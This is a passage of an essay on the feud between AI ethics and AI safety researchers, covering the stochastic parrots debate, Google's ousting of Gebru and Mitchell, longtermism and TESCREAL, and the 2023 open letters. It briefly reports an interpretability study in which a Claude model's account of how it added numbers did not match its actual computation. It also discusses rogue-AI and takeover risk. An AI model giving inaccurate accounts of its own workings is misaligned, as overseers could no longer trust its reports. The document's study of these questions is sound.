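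The story supports two separate conclusions. The first is that O can't connect words to things, so if it were shown a coconut and a mango, it couldn't say which was which. This follows almost directly from how Bender and Koller define meaning and from what O has been allowed to see. The second is a prediction that O's replies will eventually give it away. Bender and Koller argue that people constantly say new things, so O would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But memorising isn't the only way to predict text. If A and B have written enough about ropes, levers and large animals, the most efficient way to predict the next message may be to work out how those things behave, without having seen them.

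### The departures from Google

Most of these arguments would have stayed among specialists if Google had approved the parrots paper. Kahn (2020) reports in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher* that Google asked Gebru, Mitchell's co-lead, to withdraw it. She set conditions and offered to agree on a last working day if Google didn't meet them. According to the encyclopedia entry *Stochastic parrot*, the conditions included learning who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. Google refused and told her it was accepting her resignation, but Gebru says it fired her.

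Jeff Dean, then head of Google AI, told staff that the paper had reached reviewers only a day before its submission and had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. The draft that MIT Technology Review read had 128 references and mentioned some of that work but argued that it wasn't enough. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of their literature review. More than 1,400 employees signed a protest letter.

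In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell too. It told Axios that she had copied confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). She had also publicly criticised its treatment of Gebru. An anonymous employee who knew the review process told WIRED that resistance to research grew as the work got closer to search and advertising (reprinted in HOLO's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*). This is only one person's account, but it fits the timing, because language models were then moving into Google's main product.

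The paper's first opponent was therefore a company that was building larger models. The safety community had no part in suppressing the paper, and the effective altruist who answered Kelsey Piper saw Gebru's treatment as a bad sign for alignment researchers too. The two communities had good reason to agree on whether companies can be trusted to publish bad news about their own products.

### From a description to a badge

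Critics of the industry had wanted a short way to say that a machine can be fluent without knowing what it is talking about. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) reported a test by a critic named Smith, who asked OpenAI's GPT-3 whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with your eyes closed. GPT-3 answered once that there was nothing to worry about, because the spiral stairs curve outwards. Further attempts produced a yes, a no and a question about whether he owned a television. Smith concluded that such programs don't know what any of the words mean.

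Within days of ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". He was jokingly accepting the description while denying that it is an insult, since people might be predicting words too. He offered no evidence for this. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) reads the tweet as an attempt to defuse a description that undermined Altman's claims to be building AI. In the slides for the lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) places the common retort "how do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?" just before a discussion of what it means to treat people as less than human.

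Each side now understood the phrase differently. Bender's (2023) outline for a student conference talk that September began with form and meaning, moved on to the parrots paper, and ended with "combatting AI hype". For her side, using the phrase meant rejecting the industry's account of itself. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, heard a refusal to look at what the systems did. In *Should GPT exist?*, he listed the complaint that GPT was "merely a 'stochastic parrot,' a glorified autocomplete" among the contradictory things that people were angry about. The American Dialect Society chose the phrase as its AI-related word of 2023. Even the Future of Life Institute cited the parrots paper that year, in its letter asking for a pause.

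Opinion about language models didn't originally divide along these lines. When GPT-3 was released, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) dismissed it as "just a bigger GPT-2" on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about superintelligence. On the other side, Bender and Koller had called what models learn from text "very useful in applications" and thought the models might become part of a full solution to language understanding.

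The disagreement matters to the safety community because, if language models are only parrots, much of the case for worrying about their successors seems mistaken. Yet the danger depends on what a system can do, and a program could break into a hospital's computers without understanding the word "hospital". The phrase can therefore be right about meaning without showing that the models are safe.

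### What depends on weak models

Most of the 2021 paper's criticisms would hold even if language models understood everything. A perfectly intelligent system would still use electricity, its makers could still train it on undocumented text, and it could share the prejudices of whoever wrote most of that text. Some of the problems get worse as models improve. Bender and colleagues warned that more fluent machine translation hides errors, because readers no longer see the clumsy phrasing that would have made them suspicious.

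The claim that no understanding is taking place is the exception. The paper's complaint about wasted research also depends on it, because work on enlarging models is misdirected only if it doesn't lead to anything useful.

The prediction about arithmetic failed almost at once. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reported that GPT-3 got every two-digit addition in the test right when the prompt included worked examples. OpenAI released the paper in May, some weeks before Bender and Koller's conference, and GPT-3 was a pure language model by their definition. In July 2025 a version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score confirmed by the contest's coordinators. The problems were new, so Gemini couldn't have remembered the answers, and models have improved since.

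Bender replies to results of this kind in the 2026 article, arguing that good scores don't establish an ability such as reasoning unless someone has a theory of how the system produces them. Testers may misinterpret what the model is doing. This happened with BERT, which did surprisingly well on a test of arguments until researchers altered the questions so that certain words no longer gave the answers away. Its score then fell to chance.

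Research on the inside of models has begun to supply such explanations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how one of Anthropic's Claude models adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. This is a method for adding, and the phrase "stitching together sequences" describes it badly. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described the school method of carrying the one. That explanation was plausible text that didn't match what the model had done, which is much closer to what Bender would have expected.

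Programming is even harder to reconcile with the octopus thought experiment. Bender and Koller imagined a model that had read all the Java code on a public website and was then asked what a program would output. They called this test ridiculous because the code alone doesn't show how to run it. Companies now sell language models as "agents" that write a program, run it, read the error messages and try again. O got away with the catapult because A read sense into an empty reply, but a generous reader can't explain the agents' successes, since a program either runs or it doesn't. Agents still make plenty of mistakes, some of them absurd.

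Defenders of the octopus argument can say that these systems have had more than form to learn from. Bender and Koller granted that a machine could learn some meaning from photographs, records of whether a conversation succeeded, or tests that pair a program's inputs with its outputs. Many current models train on images, on human ratings of their answers, and on whether their code works. But this defense limits the 2020 argument to a kind of system that few people now use, so the argument can't also show that today's chatbots are parrots.

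Bender hasn't accepted that conclusion. In the 2026 article she writes that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are "at a fundamental level" still only manipulating linguistic form. She compares them with ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions, and that people confided in anyway. She calls AI a "parlor trick" or, in the title of her 2025 book with the sociologist Alex Hanna, *The AI Con*. She describes the trick as a combination of text that makes people imagine a mind, a single label that makes unrelated products seem as impressive as the chatbots, and hidden workers who label the data and check the output. "AI is always people," she and Hanna write. The 2020 paper was cautiously optimistic, but her lecture recommends refusing the products, arguing that each refusal makes the next one easier.

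Her evidence that the products don't work comes partly from *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Deborah Raji and colleagues. By Bender's account, they found that most writing about AI, including proposals for regulation and ethical use, assumes that the systems do what their makers claim. They then sorted a database of documented failures into four groups: systems that attempted something impossible, systems that were badly engineered, systems that broke down in ordinary use or under attack, and systems whose sellers had misrepresented what they could do.

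Much of this still holds. Better language models won't make it possible to detect criminality from a face, because the face doesn't contain that information. A regulator should check whether a fraud detector detects fraud before asking whether it is fair. But a collection of failures can't show how often systems fail, because people don't report the cases where they work. It was a warning about particular products and doesn't support the belief that AI in general is a sham. Raji and colleagues' question is also useful to safety researchers, who need to know whether a method for controlling a model does what its inventors say.

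### Did the dispute produce testable claims?

The argument behind "stochastic parrots" was precise at first. Bender and Koller defined their terms, said what a machine trained only on text could never do, and gave a specific arithmetic problem as an example. Few people arguing about AI have made their claims so easy to test. The safety community didn't prompt this precision, since it wasn't their rival in 2020. They were answering language researchers and companies who had claimed that their models "understand".

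The phrase became less useful for making predictions once people used it to show which side they were on. If every new success counts as better imitation, no result could count against the claim that models are parrots. Altman's reply that people are parrots too is no easier to test, because it implies that being a parrot rules out no human ability. Bender's demand for rigorous testing is more useful than either slogan. Someone who thinks a model only manipulates form could name in advance a task it should fail, with misleading clues removed, as researchers once did for BERT, and someone who thinks it understands could name a failure that would change their mind.

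## How did longtermism become what AI ethics defined itself against?

In 2021, the year of the parrots paper, the philosopher Émile Torres published two long attacks on longtermism. Until then, ethics researchers had mostly criticised companies and their products. Torres criticised the moral philosophy of people who worried about extinction, and within two years Gebru and others were explaining their own work partly as a rejection of that philosophy. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing the longtermist argument, which consists mostly of multiplication.

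### The longtermist sum

Longtermists start from three claims: people who will live in the future matter as much as people alive now, there may be far more of them, and we can affect how their lives go or whether they live at all. Many people could accept all three and conclude only that governments should plan further ahead. Strong longtermists conclude that effects on the far future usually decide which action is best. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two Oxford philosophers, say that we can often begin by ignoring an action's effects in the first hundred or even thousand years, and that short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers."

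Torres quotes Greaves and MacAskill in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), along with one of their calculations. The calculation assumes that a hundred trillion people (10¹⁴) will live in the future if humanity survives, and that someone can reduce the near-term chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or one in a hundred million (10⁻⁸). Multiplying the two gives 10⁶, so Greaves and MacAskill count the reduction as equivalent to saving a million lives. Torres imagines them choosing between two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that makes this tiny change to the odds. By their calculation, the two choices would be equally good.

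Bostrom's numbers are much larger. He assumes only a 1 per cent chance that 10⁵⁴ conscious beings, most of them in computer simulations, will one day exist. Even then, he writes, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives.

Longtermists focus on AI because they think it is both the largest danger and one that money can reduce. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that if 10²⁴ people could live in the future, every $100 spent on making superintelligence safe does as much good as saving a trillion lives. This implies that each $100 lowers the risk by one in a trillion, so a billion dollars lowers it by one in 100,000. That is a fairly modest guess, but the estimate is so high almost entirely because the assumed population is so large.

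Philosophers have several objections to this reasoning. Some argue that a person who never exists can't be deprived of anything, so creating happy people is neutral, not good. They would count only the deaths and leave out the people who would never be born. Some effective altruists agree.

Another objection is that nobody can measure the difference between a probability of 10⁻⁸ and one of 10⁻¹⁰, although the expected value changes a hundredfold. Someone who always maximizes expected value must also give in to any stranger who promises a large enough reward, however unlikely he is to deliver it. Philosophers call this puzzle Pascal's mugging. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply to Torres in a magazine with ties to effective altruism, says that longtermist philosophers regard such cases as paradoxes and try to resolve them. That is fair, but they haven't agreed on a solution.

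The sum also assumes that the danger passes. Toby Ord, another Oxford longtermist, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at one in ten over the next century. If humanity faced a risk of that size in every century, it would last about ten more centuries on average. At roughly ten billion births a century, there would be 10¹¹ future people instead of 10¹⁴, and the million lives in Greaves and MacAskill's example would fall to a thousand. A longtermist can reply that this century is special. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded much of the field, says that if people get AI right, "all the other risks become much more manageable". So the case for expecting a vast future depends partly on the hope that a friendly superintelligence will protect it.

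### A former longtermist turns critic

Torres had held these views. In *Against longtermism*, published in Aeon a few months after the first attack, they mention having written a book defending the general idea. By then they thought it "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today".

The *Current Affairs* article begins with Tallinn telling a television interviewer that climate change won't be an existential risk unless there is a runaway scenario. Like Hinton's ranking of machine takeover above discrimination, this claim is close to true by definition. Torres objects to what happens when rich people set priorities by that definition. Bostrom described the world wars and the Black Death as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", and a collapse of civilisation from which humanity recovers as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind".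 He also warned against frittering away money on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", which Torres takes to include nearly all help for the poor.

The passage most likely to alarm an ethics researcher comes from a 2013 dissertation by Nick Beckstead, who later oversaw large grants to Bostrom's institute. Beckstead wrote that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him "substantially more important than saving a life in a poor country", because richer countries innovate more and their workers produce more. Other things aren't equal, since saving a life usually costs far less in a poor country, which is why effective altruists have spent heavily on malaria nets. But Beckstead was still valuing a life partly by what it contributes to the far future. AI ethics researchers had spent years documenting systems that treated some people as worth less than others,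 and they could easily see his argument as another example.

Torres fears that people who believe paradise is at stake will feel permitted to do anything to reach it. Brennan replies that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on the extreme thought experiments. 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers charity, advises against harmful jobs, and large funders divide their money between present and future people. Sam Bankman-Fried committed an enormous fraud, but other effective altruists condemned it. Brennan is probably right about how most longtermists behave, but their restraint doesn't come from the theory. Brennan describes effective altruists "getting off the crazy train" before an argument reaches genocide, and admits that they struggle to give a principled reason for stopping where they do.

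Torres also claims that longtermism's influence is difficult to overstate. In *Remarks about longtermism*, an employee of Bostrom's institute jokes that overstating it is quite easy, since one could claim that most people have changed how they live because of it. The joke doesn't settle how much influence longtermists had among the people who fund and build AI, and Gebru turned to that question next.

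In November 2022, the month Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt, WIRED published Gebru's essay *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*. The essay blames effective altruism's influence on AI research for a race to develop harmful systems. The safety community, by contrast, saw itself as trying to prevent such a race. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*, calls Gebru's side natural allies and says that she and Mitchell deserve as much support as possible. It also quotes a tweet by Gebru about "longtermism and effective altruism bullshit".

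### The TESCREAL bundle

Gebru then approached Torres about writing a paper together. They published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human bodies and minds. Extropians and cosmists want to settle space and create new kinds of minds, and singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists, the community around Yudkowsky, try to reason better. The other two movements are effective altruism and longtermism.

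In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, an online discussion with Gebru, Torres said the acronym was useful because people like Bostrom had ties to so many of these movements that listing them all each time became unmanageable. Gebru said she was primarily interested in eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children.

Their paper makes a historical claim, a claim about what drives the industry and a claim about engineering. People often accept or reject all three together, although each needs quite different evidence.

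The history starts with Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who founded eugenics. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) reports that Gebru and Torres distinguish his movement from a second wave in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make it possible to improve people within one generation. Transhumanism connects the two. Globaia dates the word to 1957, when the biologist Julian Huxley popularized it. Huxley became president of the British Eugenics Society soon afterwards. Gebru and Torres argue that the other six movements in the bundle all have close ties to transhumanism. They add that the old prejudices survive in an obsession with IQ and in support for Charles Murray, a writer on race and intelligence.

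The link through Huxley is real, but it is weak evidence about whether AI might escape human control, or even about whether longtermism is right. Almost any idea has embarrassing origins if traced back far enough. Galton also devised the statistical idea of correlation, which fairness researchers use every day. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* applies the same method to the critics, tracing what they say about millenarianism to Christian theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century.

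A movement's ancestry can still be a reason to check it for inherited prejudice, and some of the evidence is recent. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses genetic selection as a way to make people more intelligent. Many supporters of such selection would leave the choice to parents. This is an important difference from forced sterilisation, but critics doubt that it removes the old ranking of people by worth. Racist statements by prominent figures are evidence about those figures and anyone who excuses them. Showing that such attitudes are "pervasive" in seven movements, as the paper claims, would require finding out what ordinary members believe.

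Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI. They point to current and former billionaires, including Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, who together have put tens of billions of dollars into the movements and their projects. They accept that many people who work on AGI don't share these beliefs.

This is plausible for the early years, when AGI had few other backers. It explains the present less well, because companies and their shareholders can want AGI for the money without believing in cosmism. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defines AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits.

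The bundle also includes people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays it will be responsible for deaths. Brennan still finds the label useful because both men assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will get strange quickly and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares these shared assumptions to the belief in elections that Republicans and Democrats share, which a medieval peasant would notice at once. But these assumptions can't be the main cause of the AI race, since one man who holds them wants to stop it and the other wants to speed it up.

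Other critics of the industry also have doubts about the label. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) counts Gebru and Torres among the sceptics who risk treating ideas about AGI as more uniform than they are. Seth Lazar, who argued in *Science* for a broader meaning of "safety", has called the label "highly polemical" and said it leaves out other strands in AI's history. Torres answered that whether something is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder".

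The engineering claim is the best of the three, and it is a serious argument regardless of any link to Galton. An engineer can test a bridge because she knows what load it has to carry. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* points out that AGI's builders don't agree on a definition. OpenAI's is a system that can "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which doesn't name any particular job. Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody can design tests to establish what such a system should and shouldn't do, and that an "unscoped" system is therefore unsafe.

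Many safety researchers share Gebru and Torres's worry about testing general systems, and *Concrete Problems* had already raised a version of it under the name of distributional shift. Testers can check whether a model will help someone make a weapon without listing everything else it might do, but passing that test doesn't rule out other dangers. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for particular tasks instead. A narrow purpose doesn't guarantee safety, though. Software that claims to identify criminals by their faces, for example, has a clear purpose. Many safety researchers assume that some company will build the general system anyway, so they look for ways to control it.

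### Counting only people now alive

A person can worry about extinction without being a longtermist. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone in 2040. About seven billion of today's eight billion people would still be alive then, so the expected number of deaths among them is 70 million. Lowering the chance to 0.9 per cent would save seven million of them on average, without counting anyone not yet born. If the date is 2140, though, almost everyone now alive will have died already, and the case for lowering the risk depends on people who don't yet exist.

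Brennan therefore argues that the real disagreement is about facts and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it." People will worry more about AI than climate change if they think AI might cause extinction within 30 years, and more about climate change if they don't.

The case for reducing extinction risk doesn't depend on longtermism when the risk is large, near and easy to reduce, but it can when a funder can make only a small difference. Greaves and MacAskill value a reduction of one in a hundred million at a million lives, while someone who counts only the seven billion people now alive would value it at 70. By their estimate, a billion dollars buys a reduction of one in 100,000, which would save 70,000 living people on average, at about $14,000 each. Charity evaluators usually put the cost of saving a life with malaria nets at several thousand dollars, so a donor who counted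 only the living would buy nets. If the money worked ten times as well as Greaves and MacAskill guess, the same donor would fund AI safety, and nobody knows the true figure to within a factor of ten.

Many safety researchers aren't longtermists, but Gebru and Torres say the ideologies can drive the field even if the people in it don't hold them. A researcher may owe her job to a funder who thought about 10⁵⁴ simulated people, even if she never has. This fits what Ahmed and colleagues found about how the safety community passes on its beliefs. It's a good reason to ask who chose the research questions, but it doesn't make the answers wrong. It's also hard to infer the ideology from the grants, because a funder who expects dangerous AI within a decade would pay for much the same research whether or not she gives moral weight to people not yet born.

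The two sides disagree less about policy than their dislike suggests. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which isn't far from Yudkowsky's position. They differ over what should come afterwards. The longtermists Torres criticises hope eventually to build a safe superintelligence and fill space with new minds, and Torres wants neither. Brennan says the dispute is entirely about what utopia should look like, and traces Torres's view to a complete rejection of technological progress. Torres has written in favour of slowing or halting innovation, and Brennan is right to ask what would happen to premature babies who depend on machines. But Torres can be wrong about economic growth and still be right that the longtermist calculation leads to unacceptable conclusions.

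### New names for old commitments

Opposition to longtermism changed how some ethics researchers described themselves more than it changed what they wanted. The parrots paper had made its demands without mentioning extinction. Two years later, Gebru and her coauthors on the paper answered the pause letter in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute she founded after Google. They made similar demands, but presented them as the alternative to longtermism, which they called "a dangerous ideology". DAIR has since published a page on the subject, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, about how AGI became a dominant goal in AI.

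The parrots paper had put the word "safety" in inverted commas. In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres accuse AGI companies of using the word to avoid accountability, then use it themselves in calling for "well-defined, well-scoped systems that prioritize people's safety". Opposing an ideology helped them explain why complaints about energy use, badly documented data and underpaid workers belonged together.

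The people the label described reacted to it less predictably. Andreessen put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile (Torres, 2023, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*), much as Altman had called himself a stochastic parrot. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist, though the label implied he was great friends with them. Brennan observed that effective altruists often accept the argument about AI without accepting transhumanism. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) call it an oversimplification to say that safety researchers are uniformly committed to strong longtermism. They also mention the equally crude belief that ethics researchers deny what AI can do.

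Some safety-minded organisations also distanced themselves from effective altruism. In 2025 Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told WIRED that she didn't identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. A critic could fairly reply that the company's early funding tied it to the movement, since Tallinn led its first round of investment and Bankman-Fried its second.

Criticism from Gebru and Torres was only one reason safety researchers distanced themselves from longtermism. *Concrete Problems* had already kept its distance from the futurists in 2016, and after FTX collapsed in November 2022, the damage from sharing a label with Bankman-Fried was obvious without critics pointing it out. Safety researchers also needed longtermism less as they came to expect dangerous AI sooner. Someone who thinks it may arrive before her children finish school can argue for safety without appealing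 to the interests of trillions of future people.

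## What did the open letters of 2023 make each side say about itself?

In 2023 people in both communities addressed open letters to governments and the public. A researcher who signs an open letter accepts its whole account of what is wrong, who caused it and who should fix it, even if he or she has private reservations. The letters therefore show how each side wanted outsiders to see it, and the signatures show how many people were willing to appear on both sides.

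### The pause letter and its first footnote

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March but became public on 28 March, probably because of an embargo. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) say that the letter reached social media too early and that some people maliciously added false names to it. *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reported more than 1,100 signatures by the night of 28 March. By 5 May the institute counted 27,565.

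The institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write common safety rules for outsiders to audit. The letter gives its reasons as questions about whether to let machines spread propaganda, automate even fulfilling jobs, become "nonhuman minds" that might replace people, and perhaps take control of civilisation. Propaganda and jobs were familiar subjects in AI ethics, and a person could sign for those reasons alone. The signers included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, but also the economist Daron Acemoglu and Gary Marcus, who has long doubted that language models are close to general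 intelligence. Fortune (2023) began its report with Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, which probably didn't reassure people already worried about billionaires' influence on AI.

The letter's first footnote cites research in support of its opening claim, that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. The list is alphabetical, with "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" first and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* second. "Stochastic Parrots" is an odd choice because it doesn't support the part of the claim about intelligence. Bender, Gebru and their coauthors had described risks to society, but they had also denied that language models understand anything.

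The parrots authors replied on 31 March in the DAIR statement that called longtermism a dangerous ideology. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including one for provenance and watermarking systems, which record where a text or image came from or hide a mark in it so that people can tell when a machine made it. They pointed out that they had proposed this themselves in 2021. They also agreed that unelected technology leaders shouldn't make decisions of this size, but they didn't want industry-funded academics to make them either. The two sides agreed on more than the authors acknowledged. The institute wanted companies to be liable for harm their systems cause, and DAIR wanted the builders of these systems to be accountable for their outputs, which is much the same demand.

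They were less fair in claiming that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms". One of the three harms they then listed was the spread of synthetic media, which is the subject of the letter's first question and of the watermarking proposal they had just endorsed. They were right, or nearly right, about the other two. The letter doesn't mention the workers who label data or the artists whose work companies took, and it touches on the concentration of power only in the remark about technology leaders.

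### Why agreement didn't lead to a common front

The two groups could have campaigned together for watermarking even if they disagreed about nearly everything else. Part of the reason they didn't goes back to the parrots paper. Its authors thought that calling software a "powerful digital mind" is itself harmful, because it encourages people to trust a chatbot's output and to hold the machine responsible instead of the company. That made it hard for them to sign a letter full of such language for the sake of one good clause. They also thought a pause addressed the wrong question. The race to build bigger models was not "a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run", and they wanted the law to change what companies build. They never said whether a six-month delay would do any good.

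*AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023), published three days later by the American research institute Data & Society, referred to "our friends at DAIR" and identified another real difference. Data & Society wanted government to regulate AI and didn't want the industry to set the values for its own systems. The pause letter also called for regulators, but it proposed that the laboratories help write the safety rules.

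Relations between the people involved also help explain why there was no joint appeal on watermarking. The Stochastic Parrots authors called the Future of Life Institute a longtermist organisation and said they weren't surprised by its letter, but were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed it. According to the institute, its staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts such as Bengio and Russell and the heads of several other organisations, and everyone else saw it only when asked to sign. The institute cited the Stochastic Parrots authors but apparently didn't ask them what they thought. A joint appeal would have required talking to them beforehand.

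The institute did respond to the complaint about present harms in the FAQs. It listed discrimination, bias, effects on labour and environmental damage as "deeply concerning", thanked the people who work on them, and wrote that these problems and those of more advanced AI "are not mutually exclusive challenges". Neither discrimination nor the environment appears in the letter itself. Criticism probably prompted the list, since the institute kept the FAQs open to answer questions and public discussion, but by then thousands of people had already signed the letter.

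### Twenty-two words

By May the argument had spread to Hinton's warnings. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded by asking people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". Two weeks later, on 30 May, Hinton signed the shortest of the year's letters.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence calling for the reduction of extinction risk from AI to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the centre, told the New York Times that the statement was kept short to unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about particular risks or remedies (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). He thought a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. A longer statement would also have given some potential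 signers a reason to refuse.

The single sentence also suited the centre's aim of creating "common knowledge" of how many experts were concerned about the most severe risks. The preamble says that people can find it difficult to voice this concern. A researcher who worries privately may assume that colleagues would laugh, but that fear loses its basis if everyone can see that those colleagues have signed. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private. For this purpose the names mattered more than the sentence. More than 350 people signed at first, including Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader from Meta did. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben also signed, as did the law professor Laurence Tribe and Marian Croak, who led Google's centre for responsible AI.

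One of the chief executives who signed was Dario Amodei of Anthropic, first author on *Concrete Problems*. He was now endorsing the kind of worry that paper had avoided, though he was not necessarily contradicting himself, since AI had improved enormously in the seven years since.

Roose notes that few people from the leading laboratories had signed the pause letter, which would have required their employers to stop their most important work for half a year. To build its coalition, the centre gave up specific demands in the May statement, so an executive could sign it and still order a larger model.

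The signed statement also left out present harms, such as wrongful arrests, and mentioned only extinction, pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) does call it "crucial" to address the harm that people across the world already feel from AI. In it, Hendrycks adds that industry and governments should confront future dangers while they deal with immediate ones such as misinformation. But the signers endorsed only the statement, so an ethics researcher who looked only at what they had signed would not see these acknowledgments.

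### What the critics wrote

The most careful criticism of the statement appeared the same day, in Lazar, Howard and Narayanan's *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They accept that the chance of an AI system going rogue may have risen, but object that "risk from AI" suggests a machine acting on its own, when a "rogue human" with a machine's help could do the same damage much sooner. They argue that the greatest dangers of past technologies came from the people who controlled them and used them to gather wealth and power, and that company heads who had just signed the statement were in the best position to do that. Howard runs fast.ai, which teaches people to use machine learning, and Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton.

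They also present the signers with a dilemma. If existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders should shut their data centres and hand everything to governments. If the danger depends on a scientific advance that nobody can predict, harms already under way should come first. Many safety researchers would reject both halves, because they think the danger is some years off and that preparing for it will also take years. A company head can add that his rivals would carry on if he stopped, a belief that is suspiciously convenient for him but may still be true. The dilemma works better as an objection to the word "priority". The sentence ranks AI with nuclear war but doesn't specify how soon the danger might come or what anyone should do about it, so it gives a government very little to act on.

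Lazar and colleagues also accuse the industry signers of calling for regulation that would cement their own power. The statement contains no such call, though Sam Altman had made one elsewhere that month when he supported government licences for companies that build the largest models. Lazar himself had signed the pause letter, according to Daily Nous, so he was evidently willing to support the Future of Life Institute when he agreed with its demand.

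The executive committee of FAccT, the main conference on fairness and accountability, whose five members included Lazar, answered in June with its own statement. The committee welcomed "the growing calls" for AI that protects the public interest. It wrote that its field had long anticipated harms, from biased algorithms that deny people life-saving health care to language models that worsen misinformation, and said policymakers should use the tools the field had already developed. The statement named no opponent and didn't mention extinction. VentureBeat introduced it as "unlike the previous petitions". More than 150 people had signed by then, and the number later passed 250. Alondra Nelson, who signed, also shared on Twitter a working group's view that both present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" deserve urgent attention.

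*Nature* was much blunter in its June editorial. In the headline, it told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and it ended by calling talk of existential risk "fearmongering" and asking for serious discussion of "actual risks". Huw Price, a philosopher who had signed the pause letter, and Matthew Connelly, the director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, quote the editorial to answer it.

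Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, reply that, as in safety engineering, the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone may ignore it. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its rubber seals in cold weather. NASA's management said it aimed for no more than one catastrophe in 100,000 launches, while the engineers Richard Feynman asked put the risk at about one in 100. Price and Connelly suggest that if a technology might threaten the human species, society should tolerate at most the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about one in ten million. They say *Nature*'s editors could not possibly have shown that AI is safer than that.

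This is a good argument against telling people to stop talking. It is less useful for deciding how much attention the danger should get, because nobody can estimate its probability to anything like one part in ten million, and the same argument would justify attention to any sufficiently horrible story. Price and Connelly try to exclude mere stories by relying on experts, but they concede that these experts are in a weaker position than the Challenger engineers, who had designed the part that failed.

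In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and Hanna (2023) deny that the right experts were speaking. They say the real threat is wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, not the "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". They also point to wage theft by software that manages workers, and to the badly paid and often traumatic job of labelling data so that a chatbot's worst output never reaches the public. They compare chatbots to enormous versions of the Magic 8 Ball, a toy that answers any question with a stock phrase.

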